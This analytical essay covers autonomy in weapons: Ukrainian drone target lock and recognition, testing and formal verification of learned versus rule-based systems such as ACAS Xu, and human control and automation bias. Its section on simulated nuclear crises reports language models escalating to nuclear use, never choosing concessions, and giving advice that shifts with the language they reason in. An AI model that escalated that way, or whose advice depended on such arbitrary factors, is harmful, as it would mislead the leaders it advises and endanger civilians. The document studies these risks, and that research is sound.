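Jamming has been the main reason for giving drones in Ukraine more autonomy, because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russia and Ukraine had both been putting more effort into drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely on short-range explosive drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

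The best-documented function is terminal guidance, or target lock. The pilot picks out a target on the video feed and marks it, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent describes the software as fairly simple and compares it to the focus tracking in a digital camera. The software follows whatever the pilot marked without having to identify it.

Under most official definitions, a drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the individual target. But nobody can call off the attack once the drone loses its link to the operator. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in the last several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian to walk up to a targeted vehicle or for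 a soldier to surrender.

In several accounts, people still choose the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that every system in use kept significant human involvement, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports CSIS's finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield independently finds, selects and engages targets.

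Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and then recognise military equipment by themselves during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Such a drone could be homing in on a vehicle that a person has already chosen or choosing one itself, and only the second would make it an autonomous weapon.

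Recognition software can also influence the human choice, because an operator who still makes the final decision may be choosing from what the software has found. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quotes praise for software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it, even when the operator can't see the target.

The furthest-reaching claim comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, which told New Scientist that in a test near Bakhmut in about 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays this account, adding that the test was a one-off and that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. A later article in the same journal (2026) still treats the account as a claim to verify. The maker has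 a commercial interest in being first, so its word alone doesn't establish what happened. Even if the account is true, CSIS could still be right about the weapons in regular use.

| What the drone does | What a person chooses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a marked target after losing its link | The individual target | Consistent accounts from soldiers and journalists |
| Navigates by matching the ground to stored images | The destination | The defence ministry and an analyst in a drone regiment |
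| Recognises military equipment on the final approach | The mission, and perhaps the individual target | The defence ministry's description |
| Attacks whatever it finds in an area | The area and the time | One maker's account of one test |

Ukrainian specialists see risks in going further. One warns in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. Pressure to accept such risks is still growing. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

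### Can trained recognisers discriminate better than fixed profiles?

Trained recognisers have the strongest case when compared with the crudest fixed rules. A mine's weight threshold can't separate soldiers from civilians, whereas a camera can register a uniform, a rifle or a child's height. In principle, extra information can't raise the lowest achievable error rate, because a rule could ignore whatever didn't help.

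Devitt argues that systems with more up-to-date information than people have could prevent some unjust harm. If a child walked into a building after a missile had been launched at it, a weapon that detected the child could turn away, while an ordinary missile would continue. Devitt also suggests that a drone which normally confirms targets in several ways might have to withdraw if it lost all of them except its own camera. These are philosophical arguments about what such weapons could do, and Devitt gives no measurements of how well any weapon does it.

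The hit rates that makers publish don't show whether a drone can tell an army lorry from a civilian one. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade, in which a vision module costing about $70, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%. Fewer misses may well spare some bystanders, but this figure measures how often drones hit the targets their pilots had chosen.

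A better test would run a trained recogniser and a fixed profile on the same mixture of military and civilian objects and compare their false detections when both find the same share of real targets. The trained system would probably make far fewer false detections than a mine, but it might not make fewer than Phalanx, because a crude profile can be very selective when almost nothing harmless fits it.

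More accurate weapons can do more total harm if armies use them more freely, because the number of wrongful attacks depends on how many harmless objects a weapon encounters as well as on its error rate. Suppose a recogniser cuts the error rate to a tenth, and commanders then trust it enough to use it in towns, where it encounters 100 times as many civilian vehicles. Wrongful attacks would rise tenfold.

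### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model produces text instead of a score. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, then adjust it to give answers people rate highly. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A model could still affect such a decision through the analysis and options it gives leaders.

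The most widely reported experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

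On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a numerical value but showed the models only descriptions. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by accident.

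Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure counts a game if either side reached the level, so it is higher than the rate for any single model:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

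Even these rates may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. They count any action at or above the level of tactical use, including a threat of strategic attack, which ranks higher. In one game, Claude chose that threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that the accident rule then raised. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

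GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game without one, but won 75% of the games that had one. Its median peak on Payne's scale was also higher with a deadline, rising from 175, roughly nuclear posturing, to 900, above a strategic nuclear threat. A test without deadlines would have made the model look much safer. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

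### What the crisis games can and cannot tell us

Payne's scoring rules favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns. A player trying to win under these rules has good reason to escalate, and none of the people in the simulation were real. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that nobody was giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models were already advising human strategists.

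In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in a simulated border crisis between two AI players. When the players could set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after one side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective, not the model's disposition, drives escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

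Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training text. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about what human leaders would do.

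These explanations are compatible. An explicit objective greatly changed League and Dawson's results, so the game's design must matter. But Payne's three models played under the same rules, and Claude reached strategic threats more than twice as often as Gemini, so the model matters too.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test that used single questions instead of games. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts, built from 151 scenarios, five times each. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

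The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is partly a matter of counting. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices a turn, or 31 choices in all. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in scenario, scoring and repeated play. Even a low rate per answer could add up if a model advised leaders throughout a long crisis.

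Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models were frozen, but their answers varied because language models normally choose each word partly at random, weighted by probability, and because the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Turning off the randomness would make the answers repeatable but would also hide from users how close the model came to recommending something else.

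Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. They had no answers from human experts for comparison, so they can't tell whether a model is more or less cautious than the people it would advise.

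A change in advice is harder to defend when it depends on the language a model reasons in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up that kept the prompt in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The game was artificial and each rate comes from 30 runs, but the strategic position and the rules were the same in every language.

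Asking a model the same question many times reveals random variation, but not a bias that affects every answer. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Comparing different models reveals more. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers, so the advice a leader received would depend partly on which company's model the government had bought.

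## How predictability is tested in fixed-rule and learned systems

Engineers can assess what a weapon's software will do by analysing it or by running it many times and counting its failures. Analysis works best on written rules, and engineers usually test trained models with trial runs, but both methods are useful for both kinds of system. Even so, each method leaves much about the software's behaviour uncertain.

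### Tracing requirements and testing branches

In requirements tracing, engineers link each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check those lines. For example, the designers of an air-defence gun might require that it never fire at anything slower than 200 metres per second, and engineers would link that requirement to the relevant code and tests. They can then find requirements the programmers forgot to implement and code that no requirement calls for. Engineers can rarely trace requirements this way in a trained recogniser, because no identifiable group of its weights carries out a particular requirement.

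Branch testing checks that each decision in the code works both ways. Testers give the gun's software one object that is faster than 200 metres per second and one that is slower, and see whether it treats them differently. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has 60 such outcomes, which a few dozen runs will easily cover. But the same 30 conditions have

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 12 days. With 40 conditions it would take about 35 years.

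Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot battery was in automatic mode, its launchers became ready, and interference created a false track. Testers could have tried both settings of every switch without combining those three conditions. Eight well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings among 30 two-setting conditions, but combinations of three or more need more runs, and testers must think to include the crew's procedures among the conditions.

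Many inputs are numbers with far more than two possible values. An hour-long test would have had little chance of exposing Patriot's clock error.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover all the combinations at once. Suppose the gun fires only if 30 conditions are all true, and one of them is that the captain has armed it. If the captain hasn't armed it, the gun doesn't fire, whatever the other 29 conditions are. This argument covers more than half a billion combinations of those 29 conditions without running any of them. Proof software can build similar arguments for programs too long for people to work through by hand.

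A proof covers only the property engineers stated, under the assumptions they made. For example, proving that a gun won't fire unless it is armed doesn't show that it will fire at the right targets once armed. Even a valid proof that Patriot's tracking formula was correct in ordinary arithmetic would not have prevented the failure at Dhahran, because the computer's 24-bit registers limited its precision.

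Proving that the code obeys the rule "never fire at an airliner" is even harder. Because the code works from radar returns, engineers would first have to describe mathematically how every airliner might look on radar, including one with a broken transponder. If their description omitted airliners in a steep descent, the proof would not cover them.

### Counting failures

For a trained recogniser, testers mostly collect examples and see how often it is wrong. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually quote the 95% upper bound, the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

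(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Supporting a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the number needed for the 1 in 10,000 target rises to about 47,000.

The same arithmetic applies to written rules. Even if all nine of Patriot's engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 succeeded, that record alone would only support a failure rate below about 28%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a lower figure than 3 ÷ *n*.) Before the war, the Army would have needed three million realistic encounters without a mistake to show that Patriot would attack in fewer than one in a million encounters with friendly aircraft. No army can stage that many with real aircraft, so most would have to be simulated.

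Testers can also overcount *n*. A drone's camera may record 30,000 frames in a day, but if they show only 100 vehicles, the frames of each vehicle are nearly identical, so the real number of trials is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.01%.

### When the trials don't match the use

The bound on the failure rate holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet. Suppose the recogniser makes no mistakes in 30,000 test scenes, 1% of which contain snow. Its failure rate over the whole mixture is probably below 0.01%. But only 300 of the trials contained snow, so the bound for snow alone is 1%, and an army that uses the drone through a snowy winter can rely only on that figure. A test with no snow scenes would provide no bound for those conditions.

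Distribution shift of this kind can be large even when the task looks the same. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network trained on German road signs. It classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian images and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its makers had removed every type of sign that the German collection lacked. The error rate on Chinese signs was about five times what a buyer would have expected from the German test.

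In war, an enemy also chooses some of the inputs. A recogniser that fails on one image in 10,000 in random trials will fail far more often if the enemy finds out which pattern causes the failures and paints it on every lorry. The average failure rate over those trials doesn't measure this risk. Fixed-rule systems have the same weakness. For example, decoy transmitters could lure a Harpy.

*Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque AI in weapons, argues that armies want such models so that weapons can handle complicated tasks in changeable places, such as enemy-held cities. If that is right, armies will most want trained models where testers are least able to collect a representative sample. The study adds that developers may build in some randomness to stop enemies from learning how a weapon behaves, which would also make its individual outputs harder to predict.

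### Why an update reopens the question

Retraining produces a different model, so results from earlier trials may not hold for it. Testers can easily rerun the stored images and should do so, but a pass shows only that the new version still handles those images. Each reuse also weakens the evidence. If engineers produce 20 versions and keep the one that does best on a fixed set of images, part of its success will be luck with that set. Testers need new images to restore the original bound on the error rate.

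Testers can run the old and new versions of a system on the same unlabelled recordings and have people examine only the cases where the versions disagree. This finds changes in behaviour without anyone labelling thousands of frames, but it misses any mistake that both versions make.

Changes to written code need retesting too, but engineers can trace which other parts of the program use the altered lines and concentrate on those. Retraining, by contrast, may alter every weight in a learned system at once. Tracing helps less in old, tangled software, where a small change can also have unexpected effects.

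### ACAS Xu: one decision rule in two forms

Engineers built the decision rule for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, both as a table and as neural networks, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two. The system gives one of five instructions: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

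The original version used a table to match sensor readings to instructions. Software calculated the entries from a mathematical model of how aircraft encounters unfold. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous instruction and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

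Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had gone wrong, the 3 ÷ *n* bound would be 2 failures per million encounters, assuming the simulations were realistic. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out certain failures completely.

Each network has 300 internal nodes that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once every node is fixed to one of these two behaviors, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with 91 digits. The Reluplex method searches for an input that would violate a stated property, and fixes nodes only when it has to. Fixing about 10% of them was often enough to determine the rest. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

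Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| If another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
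| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

These proofs are stronger than any number of trials, but narrow. The property about an aircraft directly ahead covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this didn't fully guarantee the results.

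The last violation in the table confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 violations of the rule about the worst score turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. People had written that requirement and decided they didn't need it only after seeing it broken. Written rules can have the same problem, because a proof can't show that the requirement itself is the right one.

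### From correct advice to avoiding collisions

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft won't collide, which is what passengers and pilots care about. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but the system issues new advice every second while both aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole process. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of cases to run through the networks. They then worked backwards, second by second, from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same height. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, an encounter that began safely could end in a near-collision.

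Bak and Tran gave the networks ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every instruction at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. They still found collisions, and they made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, failed too. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft carrying the system, they could guarantee that the rounded version was safe.

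The networks' failure shows that a system can satisfy many proved properties and still fail at its main task. The networks were an early prototype, so this isn't evidence that any aircraft in service is unsafe. The lookup table would need the same kind of analysis, because correct entries don't guarantee a safe sequence of turns.

### What network verification could handle by 2026

Researchers compare software for verifying neural networks at an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams entered and the organisers used 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets of problems.

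The best tools now solve the ACAS Xu problems easily. Three of them settled all 186 questions about the original ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, Reluplex spent about 110 hours on just one of those properties, which concerns a distant, slower aircraft, and still left four networks unresolved. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors and the rest from better methods.

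Image networks are harder. The table gives results for the tool that won in 2026:

| What the network does | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on aircraft turns (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognises indoor objects as a camera moves slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sorts small photographs, after training meant to make proof easier | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

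The last two rows understate the tools' performance, because the people who set the problems left out easy cases or deliberately included hard ones. But the problems involve only very small changes. For photographs, the tools usually check whether one particular image keeps its label if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. In the indoor test, the camera movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a drone moves between two frames.

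Ladner and colleagues also report results for complete test sets. One network, trained specifically to resist small changes, labelled 83.5% of 10,000 photographs correctly. The verifier could prove for only 66% of the 10,000 that the label would stay correct under every change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under all such changes for 35%.

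Eight of the 13 verification tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. The winner did so once, and the runner-up had no recorded errors. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. Until then, a safety case that relies on one verifier depends on it having no serious bugs.

Images are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a school bus. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. For images, verifiers instead check whether the network gives the same answer for small changes to a known photograph, which is useful but doesn't establish that it recognises buses.

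### What official guidance asks for

The January 2023 edition of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. After any later change, including one that results from machine learning, testers must check that critical safety features still work and examine new operating states separately. The directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate for all weapons or a minimum number of trials, so two programmes could both comply after collecting very different amounts of evidence.

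Testers can also meet this requirement only in part, because they can try only the countermeasures they have thought of, and an adaptive enemy will look for others. For large networks, analysis can't yet cover the countermeasures that testing misses. Ladner and colleagues call verification of neural networks an open problem, and the competition's object detector is a cut-down version that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

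Schuller (2019), a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, adds in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* that testers need a numerical standard. He contrasts "do not kill more than five civilians", which testers could measure if the weapon could recognise civilians, with "do the right thing", which they could not. He thinks a weapon that hunts enemy submarines would suit measurable goals, but warns that AI confined to easily measured tasks might lose much of its military value. Lawyers who review new weapons also need a standard, because a test report is only useful to them if somebody has decided what level of performance is acceptable.

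A sensible directive would require each programme to state its failure rate, the conditions in which testers measured it, and the number of independent trials behind it. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a rate measured in fields in summer doesn't cover use in a city in winter.

### Why a real nuclear attack is beyond either method

Perimeter's rule, as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it, has three conditions, so engineers could test all eight combinations in an afternoon. They could also prove that authority never passes to the bunker while the system is switched off.

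It is hard to test whether the conditions would be true when they should be. Past nuclear tests can show how a sensor responds to a single explosion, but no data exist for hundreds of explosions across a continent while power and communications fail. With no trials of that situation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is essentially 100%.

Simulations help engineers find faults, but engineers also write the simulated attacks, so they test the system only against attacks they expect. Training makes this problem worse, because a detector trained and tested on data from the same mistaken simulation would score well when the test repeats the mistake it learned. This could happen with the trained detectors in Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system.

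Years without a false launch are weak evidence that a system is reliable. Forty such years would put an upper bound of about 7.5% on the yearly chance of a false launch, but only if the system had been switched on throughout. Perimeter is semi-dormant in peacetime, so nearly all of its record comes from a state in which it couldn't launch.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Written rules differ in kind from trained models because people can read a rule and compare it with what they intended, as the British board of inquiry did with Patriot's criteria. Testers can learn what a trained recogniser treats as a tank only by testing it on examples. The ACAS Xu table falls between the two, since anyone can look up an entry but nobody wrote the reason for it.

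Online learning also differs in kind because it changes the model after testers have examined it. A frozen model is much closer to a written rule in this respect. A small exception is that results very close to a boundary can change with how a computer carries out the calculation, so Ladner and colleagues warn that testers should use the same software and processor as the weapon.

The other differences are mostly of degree. Both kinds of system have more possible inputs than anyone can try, and the 3 ÷ *n* bound applies equally to both. Proof works for small programs and small networks, and becomes harder as either grows. The ACAS Xu networks have probably been checked more rigorously against stated requirements than much handwritten military software. A drone's image recogniser is far beyond what today's verifiers can handle, mainly because it is large and nobody can define its targets in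 terms of pixels.

Neither kind has an advantage in predicting the surroundings, which testers can forecast only by studying the place as carefully as the software.

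## What human operators can control in each kind of system

Because testing leaves doubt about what a weapon will hit, human control over it matters. People can exercise that control when they design the weapon, set its limits before activation, supervise it, and shut it down. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call control through design and testing "indirect" and control during use, such as overriding the machine, "direct".

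### Four stages of control

The last column assumes a system like Perimeter, as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it.

| Stage | Fixed-rule air defence | Drone with a frozen recogniser | Drone that learns online | Automatic retaliation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Write the conditions for firing | Choose the training data and write the firing rule | Choose how the drone learns and what learning may change | Write the conditions and decide whether a person must act |
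| Limits before activation | Set the mode, target types and friendly codes | Set the area, time and score threshold | Set the same limits, though the scores may drift | Decide whether to switch it on |
| Supervision | Watch the tracks and override, if time allows | Watch the video and intervene while the link works | Do the same, and look for changes in behaviour | Bunker officers decide whether to launch |
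| Shutdown | Hold fire, or abort an interceptor in flight | Recall the drone, or rely on a timer if the link fails | Do the same, and restore an earlier version | Cancel before contact is lost; no known way to recall the command rockets |

Limits on time and area are often the best control people have over a frozen recogniser, because they still work when the recogniser is wrong. If a drone must land after 20 minutes, it can't attack a bus that passes an hour later, whatever score the recogniser would have given the bus. An area limit is weaker than a time limit because it depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam.

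Online learning weakens any limit based on the model's score. A threshold of 0.9 that engineers set in the morning may let through different vehicles by the afternoon. Experience with other drones of the same type is also a poor guide to how a particular drone will behave. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an army sending 50 learning weapons into an urban war. One has served in an earlier conflict where snipers often used houses with certain features. It mistakes a similar house for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians, although its officers had given other units the same order without incident. Scherer argues that the user of a learning weapon must know what that particular unit has learned, whereas a soldier who can operate one howitzer can operate any other of that model. Engineers could switch off learning and restore a tested version before each mission, but the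 weapon would then have a frozen model.

The most important decision about Perimeter is whether to activate it, because by the time the bunker crew takes over, the people best placed to cancel a launch are dead or out of contact.

The consequences of shutting a weapon down also vary. Recalling a drone means losing one attack, but an officer who switches off a ship's gun as a missile approaches may lose the ship, and so has a strong reason to let the gun fire even when unsure of the target.

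### A time budget for one incoming missile

A person on the loop can veto an attack only if there is time to notice it, check it and act. Suppose that a ship's radar detects a missile at distance *R*, and that the ship's interceptor should meet it at distance *d*. If the missile flies at speed *v*, the time left for people is

(*R* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *t*₁ − *t*₂

where *t*₁ is the time the software needs to detect, track and classify the missile, and *t*₂ is the interceptor's flight time. The table uses invented figures: *d* is 5 kilometres, *t*₁ is 7 seconds and *t*₂ is 8 seconds.

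| Missile speed | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 15 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 52 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 900 metres per second | 7 seconds | None: the interceptor is already 4 seconds late |

If a careful check takes 15 seconds, an officer has time for one in either of the slower cases. Against the faster missile, the officer formally has a veto, but seven seconds is only enough time to press a button, not to check whether pressing it is right. When the radar detects the fast missile at 15 kilometres, the defence can't meet it at the planned distance even without any human delay. If it fires at once, it can still hit the missile about 3.6 kilometres from the ship.

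A large attack, like a fast one, reduces the time an officer has for each missile. If four of the slower missiles arrived together and were detected at 25 kilometres, one officer would have 13 seconds for each.

These figures are also the longest delay that designers could allow. A defence that fires as soon as its conditions are met gives the officer none of the 52 seconds. The officer can then intervene only during the interceptor's 8-second flight, and only if the crew can abort it, as Patriot crews can. The officer's ability to use a veto therefore depends partly on whether the designers programmed the system to wait.

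Extra time helps operators only if they can check the system's information against something else. Petrov could compare the satellites' alarm with what he expected of a real attack. Perimeter's officers might have many minutes, but the system would be their only source of information.

### Formal control without practical control

*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) uses the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado to show how an operator can keep formal authority but lose practical control. The Patriot crew was in the loop but lacked the information to doubt what the system reported. Speed can make this worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research by Bode and Watts on weapons that work so fast their controllers feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

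Bode and Huelss also argue that militaries' long use of highly automated air defences has set an unspoken standard for how much control is enough. Governments that now want a stricter standard would have to explain why it doesn't apply to weapons they already own. This seems to describe the politics correctly, but long use doesn't show that the existing level of control is adequate.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a person contributes to what a partly automated system does. They use information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A simplified version of their idea is

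human share = uncertainty about the final action once the machine's output is known ÷ total uncertainty about the final action

Suppose a recogniser labels half of all objects as targets and the operator reverses 2% of its labels at random. The final action has one bit of uncertainty, of which 0.14 bits remain once the machine's label is known. The operator's share is therefore 14%, even though the operator approves every attack.

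Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and they conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. But their measure captures how much the operator influences the outcome, not whether the operator exercises judgement. An operator who ignored the recogniser and decided by coin toss would score 100%. A low share may also be harmless if the machine is nearly always right and the operator steps in when it is wrong. The measure is most useful for identifying arrangements in which the person makes almost no difference.

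### Experiments on automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

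The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or younger with some university education. They came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians an 18.2% chance. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), which suggests that telling operators truthfully how well a system has been tested can influence how far they trust it.

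Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds, while civilians were right in 52%, little better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion looks doubtful. They say that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice:

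236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4 AI conditions out of 9 ≈ 524

Many of the apparent rejections were therefore probably cases in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

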